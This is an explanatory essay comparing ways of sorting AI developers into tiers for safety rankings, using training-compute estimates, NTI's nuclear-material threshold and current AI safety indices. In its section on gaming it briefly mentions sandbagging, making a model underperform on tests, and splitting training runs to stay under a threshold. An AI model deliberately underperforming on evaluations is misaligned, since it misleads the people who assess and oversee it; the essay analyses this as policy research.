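# Sorting AI developers into tiers by compute or capability: fair comparison and gaming

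## What does it mean to sort AI developers into tiers?

A ranking of AI developers is a published comparison that scores several companies on the same indicators, such as whether they test their models for dangerous abilities before release, and puts them in order. Some people who compile rankings sort the companies into tiers before comparing them. A tier is a group of actors on the same side of a threshold. A threshold (or line) is a set value of a measured quantity, such as computing power, revenue or a score on a set of tests. This practice is older than AI rankings. For example, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, ranks countries on nuclear security and separates those with at least a kilogram of weapons-usable material from the rest.

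Comparing all AI developers in a single table can mislead. According to figures in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) and *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, a language model Meta released in 2024 took about 800 times as much calculation to train as Sarvam-1, a small model from the Indian start-up Sarvam AI. If one table graded both companies on, say, guarding the model's files against state-backed thieves, and Sarvam AI got a zero, it would be hard to tell whether that was a bad result for a model that size. Meta's better mark would not be very informative either, since only the few other companies that train on the same scale make a fair comparison. Two tables, one for each tier, would help, but someone would have to choose the dividing line. A company just above it may resemble the company just below it more than it resembles the leader of its own tier.

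### What the line is for

Compilers can use a threshold to decide which developers appear in the ranking. They can also include every developer and use the threshold to split them into tiers, each ranked in its own table. Or they can use it to decide which indicators apply, so that only developers above the threshold answer questions about, for example, biological-weapons testing.

Mistakes in these three jobs have different effects. A mistake about inclusion leaves a company unassessed. A mistake about peers changes a company's rank, since the same practices might earn sixth place among seven large developers and first place among twenty small ones. Where the line selects indicators, a mistake changes the questions a company is scored on, so its total is no longer comparable with another company's unless the compilers rescale them.

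Most writing on AI thresholds concerns law, where a threshold usually decides less than it does in a ranking. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that regulators should use computing power as an "initial filter". Compute is easy to measure, so it can identify models for closer evaluation, which then determines what their developers must do. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) takes much the same view, and adds that generic thresholds on developers, as opposed to models, seem undesirable at present. If a filter selects a harmless model, the later evaluation can clear it, but a ranking normally publishes its tiers without that second stage. The argument for a compute filter therefore supports using compute to choose which developers to rank more than it supports using compute to decide which developers to compare with each other.

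### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law article, compares this total to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's performance, measured in FLOP per second, would then be the car's speed. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip running at 312 trillion operations a second for a week performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

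Outsiders usually have to estimate the figure. For a standard language model they use an approximation:

C = 6ND

C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of training tokens (the word fragments processed during training). The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. *ScAn-Bench* (2026) counts about 2 FLOP for the forward pass, which produces a prediction, and twice that for the backward pass, which calculates how to adjust each parameter.

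Take two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1. The smaller has 70 billion parameters, and Meta's training corpus held about 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The larger has 405 billion parameters and went through 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta reports the same 3.8 × 10^25 for the larger model. A line at 10^25 therefore separates the two.

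The line also separates two models from one company, which is awkward if the goal is to sort companies. Compute is measured per model, so whoever compiles the tiers needs a rule for giving each developer a single number. The obvious rule is to use the developer's largest model, which puts Meta above the line whatever else it trains. Another option is to add up the compute from all of a developer's training runs, which would rank companies that train many small models higher.

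Many recent models have a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only part of the network. For these models, N means the active parameters, those used to process a given token. *Estimation*, the method page of Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of AI models, follows this convention, and so does *ÜberWeb*. The choice can greatly change the estimate. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V4-Pro model on 33 trillion tokens, and 49 billion of the model's 1.6 trillion parameters are active. The formula gives 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP with active parameters, just under a 10^25 threshold. With all parameters it gives 3.2 × 10^26, about 33 times as much and well over a 10^26 threshold.

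| Model | N (active) | D | 6ND, in FLOP | Against a line at 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam-1 | 2 billion | 4 trillion | 4.8 × 10^22 | below |
| Granite 4.0 Micro Base | 3 billion | 15 trillion | 2.7 × 10^23 | below |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | below |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | below, by 3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | above |

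The DeepSeek row covers only pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from a large body of text. Developers then refine the model in later stages, which here would need to add only about 3% to bring the total above 10^25. Heim and Koessler say such fine-tuning usually takes around 1% of pre-training compute, though it took about 14% in one case, and they recommend leaving it out. The European Commission (2025), in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, includes it when deciding whether a model belongs in the law's stricter class. For a model this close to the threshold, the tier may well depend on the counting rule, which specifies what compute to include.

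Anyone who knows the hardware can also estimate compute by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the share of that peak they achieved. In the European Commission's example, 370,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips, at half their peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second, comes to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Providers may use either method or another, as long as they judge the estimate accurate to within 30%.

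### Other quantities a line can use

Compute has rivals, and they don't sort companies the same way.

A tier threshold can be based on the number of chips a company holds. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four give specific numbers, and one of those would start regulating at 16 H100 chips. Under the Commission's assumptions about speed, 16 H100s would need about 40 years to perform 10^25 FLOP, so a company could meet that chip threshold while remaining far below a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Chip counts measure what a company could do with its own equipment, including running finished models for customers, and a developer that rents all its computing would have a count of zero.

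At any one time, development cost follows compute fairly closely. Heim and Koessler estimate that computing costs about $7 million for a training run of 10^25 operations and $70 million for one of 10^26, assuming an optimistic rental price and excluding staff and earlier experiments. But the amount of calculation a dollar buys doubles roughly every two years on the chips used for machine learning, so a fixed compute threshold covers developers with smaller and smaller budgets over time.

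Revenue measures the company rather than any of its models. IBM, which makes the Granite model in the table, would rank low by that model's compute and high by revenue. Revenue is a reasonable guide to which developers can afford to meet heavy demands, but probably a poor guide to which are building something powerful.

The last candidate is a capability score, a number that summarises how well a model does on tests. Of the candidates, it is the closest to what a safety ranking is meant to measure. But it can't be calculated until there is a model to test, and Heim and Koessler consider it harder to measure, harder for outsiders to verify and easier to manipulate than compute.

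Capability thresholds for sorting developers differ from the danger levels in companies' own safety policies, though the two can easily be confused. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) names three such policies, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Each defines capability thresholds that trigger stronger security and deployment controls. But each company writes its own levels and applies them to its own models, while sorting developers requires running the same test in the same way on everyone's models. Suppose one developer announces that its model has reached a high level for cyberattacks and a rival announces nothing. The rival's model may be weaker, its policy may set a higher threshold, or its testers may have put less effort into bringing out the model's full ability (known as elicitation).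 MAIAM proposes using company thresholds to assign tiers, but its tiers concern which users may obtain a capability.

### Fixed lines and moving lines

A fixed threshold, such as 10^25 FLOP, changes only when somebody revises it. A frontier-relative threshold is set relative to the current leader, so it moves as the leader does. Heim and Koessler give the example of a threshold at one-tenth of the training compute of the model that used the most.

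The number of models above a fixed compute threshold grows over time. Epoch AI estimates that the first model above 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, and extrapolates to around 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, up from about 30 in April 2025. If the threshold instead moves to stay within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date, their median forecast stays at 14 to 16 models a year. Comparing these figures somewhat overstates the difference, because those for fixed thresholds are running totals, but the same forecast also shows the number of new models above fixed thresholds growing each year. All these figures count models, and the number of developers above a threshold would be lower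 because one developer may have several models.

If the threshold moves with the leading developer's figure, another developer can drop out of the upper tier without changing anything, because a rival trained a bigger model. Every developer's tier also depends on that one figure, which may be among the least certain in the table.

### When is a line fair?

Four tests cover most of what fairness can mean here. The first is whether the measure tracks what matters, which for a safety ranking is roughly the power to build models that could do serious harm. Training compute measures that power only indirectly. Heim and Koessler relate compute to loss (the model's prediction error), loss to capability, and capability to risk, with each relationship imprecise, and they call compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

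The compilers should also know the measure equally well for every company, but at present they don't. Epoch AI attaches 90% intervals to its estimates. These extend a factor of 3 either way when the developer discloses the key details, 10 when something important is ambiguous, and 31 when the estimate rests mostly on credible guesses. Its example of the widest interval is GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. A developer that publishes everything can check its tier, but a secretive one is placed by guesswork, which may be to its advantage.

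Tiers should group similar developers together. A training compute threshold of 10^25 operations puts Llama 3.1 405B in the upper tier and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pre-training run just below it. Yet Meta described its 2024 model as comparable to GPT-4, whereas *DeepSeek-V4* reports that V4-Pro, at its highest reasoning setting, beats the much later GPT-5.2 on standard reasoning tests. DeepSeek ran that evaluation itself, so the result deserves some skepticism, but it would have to be greatly overstated for the two models to be equally capable, let alone for Llama to be the stronger one.

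Finally, small errors should not change how a developer is sorted. With the Commission's 30% tolerance, the compute estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranges from 6.8 × 10^24 to 1.3 × 10^25, so the model could fall on either side of the line. The estimate for Llama 3.1 405B would have to be nearly four times too high for that model to change sides. Small errors are less likely to matter when the line falls in a wide gap between developers, though that doesn't make it a good line in other respects.

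A line between tiers can misplace developers in two ways. False inclusion puts a developer in the upper tier when it doesn't belong there, so a small developer faces demands designed for a large one. False exclusion leaves out a developer that does belong, so it is held to too low a standard or missed entirely. Lowering the line reduces false exclusions but increases false inclusions, and raising it does the reverse, so only a better measure can reduce both.

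Companies can also change a figure or an activity in order to change tier. This is gaming if there is no matching change in what the compilers wanted the tier to capture. Sandbagging, or deliberately making a model underperform on a test, is gaming. Training a smaller model to stay under a compute threshold is not gaming if the model is also weaker. Better algorithms, which get the same capability from less compute, are harder to classify. Heim and Koessler treat them as natural progress, not circumvention. That seems right about the motive, but the result is still a false exclusion, because a capable developer sits in the lower tier.

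The incentive to game comes from the notch, a sudden jump in burdens or benefits at the threshold. A common sign of gaming is bunching, where unusually many actors sit just on the favourable side. In a ranking, the favourable side isn't always obvious. A company might shrink its figures to finish first among small developers, or inflate them so that investors see it beside the leaders.

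## How does the nuclear security index use a one-kilogram line?

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) published its first Nuclear Security Index in January 2012 and the seventh edition on 15 September 2026. The index scores governments on how well they protect nuclear material from theft and nuclear sites from sabotage. NTI commissioned the research company Economist Impact to build it, and the company explained the method in detail in its account of the 2023 edition.

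The line is one kilogram of weapons-usable nuclear material, meaning highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium. NTI (2023) ranked the 22 countries with at least that much on how well they secure it. It ranked another 153 countries and Taiwan, which have less or none, on how well they support global efforts against theft. Almost every country is therefore ranked, and the line determines which others it is compared with and which indicators apply. Using different indicators makes sense because a country with no such material has no security around it to assess. Thieves could still hide there or pass through, so Economist Impact scores the countries below the line on treaties, national laws and conditions such as corruption and terrorism.

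NTI's third ranking does not use the kilogram line. It covers places with nuclear facilities where sabotage could cause a serious radiation leak. These facilities include power reactors that are running or that shut down in the past five years, and research reactors of at least 2 megawatts.

| | Materials ranking | Support ranking | Facilities ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is in it | 1 kg or more | less than 1 kg, or none | certain nuclear facilities |
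| Members in 2023, with Taiwan | 22 | 154 | 47 |
| Members in 2026, with Taiwan | 22 | 154 | 48 |
| Indicators (2023) | 21 | 9 | 18 |
| Weight of quantities and sites | 19% | not scored | 5% (sites only) |
| Weight of security and control measures | 27% | not scored | 30% |
| Weight of global norms | 19% | 45% | 23% |
| Weight of domestic commitments and capacity | 19% | 30% | 23% |
| Weight of risk environment | 16% | 25% | 19% |

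A country can have two ranks, each for a different task. The facilities ranking includes every country above the line in 2023 except Belarus and Italy, along with 27 countries below it. One of those 27, the United Arab Emirates, came fourth of 48 for protecting facilities and 15th of 154 for supporting global efforts, according to Gulf News in *UAE jumps to fourth globally in nuclear security ranking* (2026).

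### From questions to a score

Economist Impact splits each indicator into subindicators, many of them yes-or-no questions. For example, a country gets a point if its regulations require nuclear facilities to have protection against cyberattacks. A country's score for an indicator is the percentage of available points it earns. Economist Impact then combines indicator scores into category scores, and category scores into a total, using weights chosen with the help of an expert panel.

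Australia's category scores in 2023 were 94 for quantities and sites, 89 for security measures, 96 for global norms, 100 for domestic commitments and 89 for risk environment. With the weights in the table, its total is:

0.19 × 94 + 0.27 × 89 + 0.19 × 96 + 0.19 × 100 + 0.16 × 89 ≈ 93

Before this last step, Economist Impact rescales the category scores so that the lowest in the group becomes 0 and the highest 100. This didn't change Australia's score on quantities and sites, because the group's scores already ran from 0 to 100. But rescaling can make a country's score depend on which other countries are in its tier. For example, a country with 60 points in a group that runs from 20 to 100 gets a rescaled score of 50. If the lowest-scoring country leaves and the group then runs from 40 to 100, the same 60 points become 33.

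The line also creates a notch, meaning that a country's score can jump when it crosses the line. Suppose a country scores 40 for quantities and sites, 30 for security measures, 80 for global norms, 80 for domestic commitments and 70 for risk environment. Its total in the materials ranking is about 57. If it ships all its material abroad and changes nothing else, the weights of the support ranking give it about 78. (This is simplified, since the support ranking also drops two indicators from the shared categories and rescales within a different group.) The two totals come from different tests, so the higher one isn't really an improvement, though a government could easily present it as one. Still, the country had to give up its material to get the higher score, and it no longer has any plutonium or uranium for its weak security measures to protect.

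### Why one kilogram?

Economist Impact gives no reason for the one-kilogram figure where it defines the tiers. The figure is well below the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount of material needed for a nuclear explosive. According to NTI, the agency sets that quantity at 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms for highly enriched uranium.

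A country just above NTI's one-kilogram line doesn't have enough material for a bomb. The line makes more sense as a way to separate countries with something to guard from countries with practically nothing. Amounts too small for a weapon still matter because a thief could combine material from several places. A low line brings in some countries whose stocks pose little danger by themselves, but this puts little burden on them because the questions they answer are about guarding material that they do have to guard.

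A single kilogram figure is also simple. A line at one significant quantity would need a number for each material and a rule for mixtures. The rule might add fractions, so that 4 kilograms of plutonium and 12.5 kilograms of uranium, each half a significant quantity, would together reach the line. NTI counts a kilogram of either material the same, although a kilogram of plutonium is about three times as large a share of the material needed for a bomb.

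Because the line is so low, the countries above it hold very different amounts. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, in *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026), puts the world's stock at about 1,810 tonnes, and NTI (2026) says that Russia and the United States hold 79% of all such material. Together they hold roughly 1,430 tonnes, so the larger holder must have at least 700,000 times as much as a country at the line. By comparison, Llama 3.1 405B used only 800 times as much training compute as Sarvam-1.

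Economist Impact handles this by scoring the size of a country's holdings within the tier. Holdings fall into eight bands, and countries with less material get more points. In 2023 the amount of material determined about 7% of the total score, and the number of sites and the transport of material between them determined another 7%. These factors can change a country's rank considerably. The United States came 13th in the 2012 edition, and Security Magazine, in *Report Ranks Countries on Nuclear Security* (2012), reports that it would have come second but for the number of its nuclear sites. Its rank would mislead a reader who wants to know how careful the United States was, because it also reflects how much the country had to look after.

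Countries with more nuclear material don't seem to have better or worse security overall. Economist Impact ran a principal components analysis, which here derives weights from how the scores vary together. The analysis gave the quantities and sites category only 3% of the total weight, and within that category it gave the amount of material none. The company offers this as a way to explore the data, not as a replacement for the experts' weights, and 22 countries is a small sample for such an analysis. Still, the result is some evidence that a country's holdings vary almost independently of its other scores. If so, comparing small holders with large ones is fairer than it looks.

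Wealth may be a bigger problem for fair comparison. Scores in the materials ranking correlate at 0.76 with GDP per head and 0.89 with a World Bank measure of regulatory quality. Some correlation is expected, because good regulation is part of what the index is meant to measure. But a poor country above the line is still ranked against Switzerland and Norway, and the kilogram line doesn't correct for the difference in wealth.

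### Leaving the upper tier

The materials ranking covered 32 countries in 2012, 25 in 2014, 24 in 2016 and 22 in 2018, and it has stayed at 22 since. According to Economist Impact, the number fell because ten countries removed all or most of their material. Austria, the Czech Republic, Hungary, Mexico, Sweden, Ukraine and Vietnam did so between the 2012 and 2014 editions. Uzbekistan eliminated its stock by the 2016 edition, and Argentina and Poland fell below the one-kilogram line after that.

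Most of these departures came while governments were holding a series of Nuclear Security Summits, from 2010 to 2016, so it would be a stretch to credit the index for them. The pace had already dropped by early 2016, as NTI co-chairman Sam Nunn said at the launch of that year's edition (Exchange Monitor, *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Vol. 20 No. 2*).

Economist Impact counts material where it is located, whoever owns it. A country can therefore lower its total by sending material abroad, and if the recipient keeps it in the same form, the world's total doesn't change. This isn't really gaming, because the index is about theft, and thieves can no longer take that material from the country that shipped it.

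A country can rise in the materials ranking simply because others leave it. In 2012 the three highest-ranked countries were Australia, Hungary and the Czech Republic. By 2014 Hungary and the Czech Republic had left the ranking, so a country just behind them could move up two places without improving anything.

The number of countries in the tier is also a poor measure of how much material exists. Membership has been constant since 2018, but NTI (2026) finds that stockpiles are growing in several countries. The South Korean broadcaster SBS, in *미·러 핵 안보 급격히 악화…북한·이란 최하위권* (2026), reports that NTI found Russia has produced about 4,000 more kilograms since 2023, enough for over 300 weapons. Russia was already above the line, so the increase changes its score but not its tier.

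A country below the one-kilogram line is safer only in the respect that the line measures. Ukraine removed its weapons-usable material more than a decade ago, but its Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant has come under military attack. NTI can account for that danger because it ranks facilities separately.

### Secrecy and small amounts

Economist Impact works from public sources, mostly laws and regulations, and assumes that a country with good rules is more likely to have good security at each site. Some governments keep their rules secret. For the 2023 edition, the company sent preliminary scores to all 49 countries and areas that had at least a kilogram of material or relevant facilities, and 26 replied. A government that publishes nothing and doesn't reply gets either a zero or a score based on a proxy, something observable that stands in for the missing information. The company defends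 the low scores by arguing that secrecy itself reduces other countries' confidence.

In practice the penalty varies a lot. Iran, Israel and North Korea rely mainly on military or civil defence forces to guard their nuclear sites, so Economist Impact scored their on-site protection by the sophistication of their armed forces, with a cap of 4 out of 5. On-site protection is worth about 5.4 points of the total, so the cap lowers a country's total by only about one point. For some other subindicators, such as emergency response, the company assumed that the military runs a strict regime. Under these rules, a secretive country with a strong army may do fairly well, while a secretive country without one can get zero. North Korea and Iran nonetheless came last and second to last in 2026, according to SBS.

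Secrecy lowers these countries' scores but doesn't move them out of the tier. Israel doesn't publicly acknowledge its nuclear programme, so Economist Impact uses outside estimates to place it above the line. When an estimate is a range, the company uses the midpoint, so 5 to 10 kilograms becomes 7.5. A country with hundreds of kilograms would stay above the line even if the estimate were ten times too high. Estimates of training compute can be off by more than a factor of ten, and several AI models are much closer to the thresholds that apply to them.

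Public information is limited for states near the one-kilogram line. Economist Impact acknowledges that some states may hold small amounts in several places that add up to more than a kilogram. Because it relies on public sources, it groups those states with the ones that have no material.

Imagine a country with three research sites, each holding 400 grams of plutonium. Its total is:

3 × 400 g = 1.2 kg

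The stated rule puts a country with 1.2 kilograms of nuclear material in the upper tier, even if each of its sites holds less than one kilogram. But that country would probably end up in the support ranking, where none of the nine indicators covers guards, inventories or staff vetting. If it moved everything to one site, and the holding became publicly known, it would join the upper tier without having acquired any more material. Within the upper tier, the index counts only sites with a kilogram or more, so a country with one large store and three sites below that line would appear to have a single site.

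This is a false exclusion, though not a very dangerous one. The country has 15% of a significant quantity, and a thief would have to empty seven such countries to get enough for a bomb. The low line makes the gap tolerable. With a line at 8 kilograms, three sites with 3 kilograms each could go unnoticed, and they would hold enough for a weapon. (The AI version of this problem is a developer that splits its training into several runs, each below the threshold.)

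### Does the comparison with AI hold?

Nuclear material is a stock, a measurable quantity that exists in a given place at a given time. When its holder ships some out or disposes of it, there is less to steal, so a country that drops below NTI's line has usually become less dangerous, at least as a target for theft.

A developer can't reduce a model's training compute after training it. Meta can't lower the figure for Llama 3.1 405B, and the model still exists. If a ranking counts the largest model a developer has ever trained, no developer can leave the upper tier while the line stays fixed. If it counts only the latest model, a developer can leave by training the next one with less compute, even though the new model may be stronger and the old one remains. A stronger model trained with less compute is a realistic worry, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro is very probably stronger than Llama 3.1 405B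 despite its smaller pre-training run.

A model is also easy to copy. When a country ships plutonium abroad, its own total falls and another country's rises, but a developer that gives its model files to another company keeps its own copy. The recipient gets the capability without doing any of the training.

NTI also has the advantage that a kilogram of plutonium is as useful to a bomb-maker in 2026 as it was in 2012. The company and its experts have repeatedly revised the indicators and rescored old editions to keep them comparable, but they never had to move the line. A fixed compute line, by contrast, goes out of date as algorithms improve. AI also has no equivalent of the significant quantity, which would be an accepted estimate of how much compute is enough for a dangerous model. Every developer that trains a model uses some compute, so there is no obvious break between having it and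 having none.

The number of chips a developer holds is closer to a stock. An inspector could count them, and a developer that sold some could then train less on its own equipment. But chips are used to make models, so they are more like a uranium enrichment plant than enriched uranium. A developer that sells its chips still has the models it has already trained. For the 2026 edition of its index, NTI added subindicators on whether a country has enrichment and reprocessing facilities, while keeping the line at one kilogram of material.

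The best counterpart to nuclear material is the trained model, since that is what a thief would want to take. But a model has no useful equivalent of weight. Its file size is a poor measure of the harm someone could do with it, so a threshold for the model itself would have to be based on tests of what it can do.

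## How do current rankings choose which AI developers to compare?

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) already uses a test of what models can do, but only to help decide which companies to include. The institute is a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The July 2026 edition of the index, its fourth, grades nine companies on 37 indicators, such as outside safety testing and whistleblower protection, and lists them all in one table.

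### Who gets into the AI Safety Index?

The institute looks mainly for companies that have released the most capable models, or that did so in the past and are still investing in new ones. It judged capability using the 11 April 2026 leaderboard from Arena, a website where people vote for whichever of two models' answers they prefer. It also used older data on which companies had stayed near the top. These votes are only a loose guide to how dangerous a model is.

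A company can also be included without a top model. The institute wants at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia, and it keeps some companies from the previous edition. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten in April, but the institute kept it for one more edition because the company was still investing in research towards superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. DeepSeek released its V4 model after the cut-off, so it might have qualified without the exception if the institute had checked later.

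The top ten is the closest thing in the index to a numerical threshold, and it is relative to the frontier. The institute doesn't say whether it means ten models or ten companies. If it means models, and three companies each had three in the top ten, only one place would be left for everyone else.

Mistral, a French company, is new to the index. The institute doesn't say which criterion Mistral met, but the continent rule is the most likely one, since the eight companies in the previous edition were all American or Chinese. (Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but the institute calls Mistral the top European AI company, so it evidently counts DeepMind as American.) If Mistral was included for its location, the index compares it with companies chosen for their capability. Mistral would then be a false inclusion in a table of frontier developers, though including it makes more sense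 if the institute also wants to tell Europeans how their leading developer behaves.

### How the nine companies scored

Seven outside experts graded the companies in six categories, though not every expert graded every category. They used the American grade-point scale, on which an A is worth 4.0 and an F is worth 0. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each category and then averaged the six results.

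| Company | Overall score | Grade | Answered the institute's survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | no |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | no |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | no |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | no |

The institute seems to round down when it converts scores to letters. A D- requires 0.7, so xAI, which is 0.05 short, gets an F. OpenAI just misses the 2.3 needed for a C+, but the institute lists its grade as a C in the scorecard and a C+ in the text.

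The institute calls Meta, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud the "next tier" after the top three. It grouped them by their results, so the grouping doesn't affect which companies it compares or what it expects of them.

Reviewers grade against absolute standards, so a company's grade doesn't depend on which other companies are in the table, unlike a country's rescaled score in the NTI index. The institute says it expects the same of every company, regardless of size or location.

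Reviewers still have a lot of freedom, because the institute sets no fixed weights for the indicators within a category. Their comments suggest that they don't expect the same of every developer. For instance, they described Alibaba Cloud's performance on safety benchmarks as "stronger than expected".

The institute makes one allowance for companies' circumstances, which is to give reviewers a summary of the Chinese rules that bear on each category. It does this because American companies often publish voluntary commitments, whereas Chinese companies tend to follow government standards and draft laws. Reviewers decide how much this difference should count. The institute offers no similar guidance on a company's staff or budget.

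### Missing answers

Much of what the institute wants to know isn't public, so on 20 April 2026 it sent the companies a 35-question survey on subjects such as whistleblowing and outside testing. The five companies that replied took the top five places, with an average score of 1.83, while the four that didn't reply averaged 0.58. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said it had contacted Mistral "many, many times", according to eNCA's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns*.

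Some of that difference comes from the scoring itself, because replying to the survey is one of the ten indicators in the information-sharing category. Suppose reviewers weighted those ten indicators equally and gave 4.0 for a reply and 0 for silence. The effect on the overall score would be:

4.0 ÷ 10 ÷ 6 ≈ 0.07

That would move Alibaba Cloud ahead of Z.ai and raise xAI from an F to a D-, but the other ranks wouldn't change.

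The survey also gives reviewers evidence they would otherwise lack. Only Anthropic and OpenAI publish a whistleblowing policy, but Google DeepMind and Meta got credit for details they gave in the survey or for related policies. It's hard to say how much this evidence matters overall, because companies with good practices have more reason to reply. The institute admits that it often can't tell whether a company has poor practices or just discloses little. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral all got an F for governance. Some reviewers found almost nothing to assess on whistleblowing at these companies, while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation there.

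### Whom the other rankings cover

In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose about their models. They chose companies with prominent models and aimed for a mix of regions, business types and kinds of model. They excluded universities, non-profits and companies that had released no model in 2025.

The team contacted 23 companies, and seven sent in reports. It researched six others itself, including Anthropic, xAI and Mistral, because it considered them too significant to omit. The remaining ten have no score, including very large companies such as Microsoft, Nvidia and Apple, which all declined to take part. One company that declined said it wasn't an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. Microsoft therefore avoided a score by declining, even though Anthropic was scored without sending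 a report.

Personal contacts also affected the earlier selection. For *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), the team contacted 19 developers but didn't approach companies, often outside the West, where it had no connections to the leaders.

SaferAI, another non-profit, rates safety frameworks, the policies in which companies describe how they will handle catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) covers the 12 companies that promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish a framework and then did. Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) made the same promise but hadn't published a framework, so they weren't rated. Alibaba and DeepSeek never made the promise, so they weren't rated either.

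This selection rule lets a company avoid a low rating by publishing nothing. The AI Safety Index, by contrast, includes all four of those companies and gave each a D- or an F for safety frameworks.

On his site AI Lab Watch, the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman (2025) scored seven companies: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and DeepSeek. The site is no longer current, and the Future of Life Institute dates its last update to 15 September 2025.

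| | AI Safety Index | Transparency Index | SaferAI's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 9 | 13 | 12 |
| Main requirement | highly capable models | prominent models | a published safety framework |
| Numerical line | top ten on Arena, with exceptions | none | none |
| Effect of not cooperating | reviewers use public evidence | the team scores some companies and omits others | no rating without a framework |
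| Separate tables by size or capability | no | no | no |

Together the four rankings cover 20 companies, but only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI appear in all of them. The rankings also share some material, since the Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators for safety frameworks and AI Lab Watch's records of safety research. Agreement between them is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

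Current rankings don't always agree. Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, at 21% to 20%, while AI Lab Watch had Google DeepMind at 20% and Meta at 5%. The main reason is that Stelling and colleagues count only what companies commit to in their frameworks, not their research or other publications.

Sorting these companies by training compute would be difficult because the figures are hard to get. Wan and colleagues find that compute is one of the subjects companies disclose least about. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, reported 6 × 10^23 FLOP for the 2024 edition but gave no figure in 2025. If the compilers set a compute threshold, they would have to use outside estimates to place many companies.

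### One table or several?

The main argument for a single table is that similarly dangerous models need similar safeguards. If two models are equally good at breaking into computer networks, a thief can do as much damage with either. A small developer may find it harder to pay for good security, but its model would be just as dangerous if stolen.

This argument is strongest if every company in the table has a highly capable model. The Arena criterion helps ensure this, because a small company normally gets in only by building a model that competes with the leaders'. The argument is weaker for companies that got in through an exception. DeepSeek was outside the top ten in April, and Mistral may have been too.

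The case for several tables combines two claims about smaller developers, that they have fewer staff and that their models may be less dangerous. The claim about staff has some support. Stelling and colleagues scored only frameworks, partly because larger companies publish more and could have an advantage if every document counted. Companies also gained almost 10 points out of 100 on average by clarifying or correcting their disclosures after Wan and colleagues sent out their first scores. AI21 Labs is not a large company, but it gained the most, 19 points, so a small company can find time for this work if it wants to.

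The claim about danger is probably the stronger reason for separate tables. A company whose model can't help anyone make a biological weapon has little reason to run an expensive trial of how much it helps, so giving the company a zero for not running one would mean little.

These two claims also imply different ways of dividing companies. The compilers should divide them by capability if the concern is danger, and by headcount or revenue if the concern is staff. But dividing by headcount or revenue would place easier demands on a small company with a very dangerous model, so a shortage of staff is a better reason to help a company meet a standard than to lower it.

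Indicators can also account for a company's circumstances without a second table. A developer that rents its computing may not know how much energy its training used, because only the cloud provider has the figure. Wan and colleagues give the developer the point if it says it lacks the figure and names who has it.

Mistral's own complaint was about openness, not size. It said the AI Safety Index penalises its approach of letting customers download and modify its models, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. Mistral has a point on at least one indicator, which covers whether a developer stops others from removing a model's safeguards through further training. That is very hard to do once anyone can download the model.

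But a company that releases open models can still publish a safety framework or answer a survey, and Mistral did neither. It also ranked in the bottom three of the Transparency Index with Mistral Medium 3, a model that customers could use online but not download. On average, developers of downloadable models scored higher in that index than the others.

### Does size explain the low scores?

Size doesn't fully explain the scores. Anthropic scored higher than Google DeepMind, which Google funds, and Alibaba Cloud got a D- despite belonging to one of China's largest technology companies. In the Transparency Index, AI21 Labs came third of 13 with 66 points, though its flagship model from the year before took only about a seventeenth of 10^25 FLOP to train. xAI tied for last with 14 points for Grok-3, which took far more compute. But disclosure takes fewer resources than most safeguards, so a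 small company that does well on transparency might still struggle with other safeguards.

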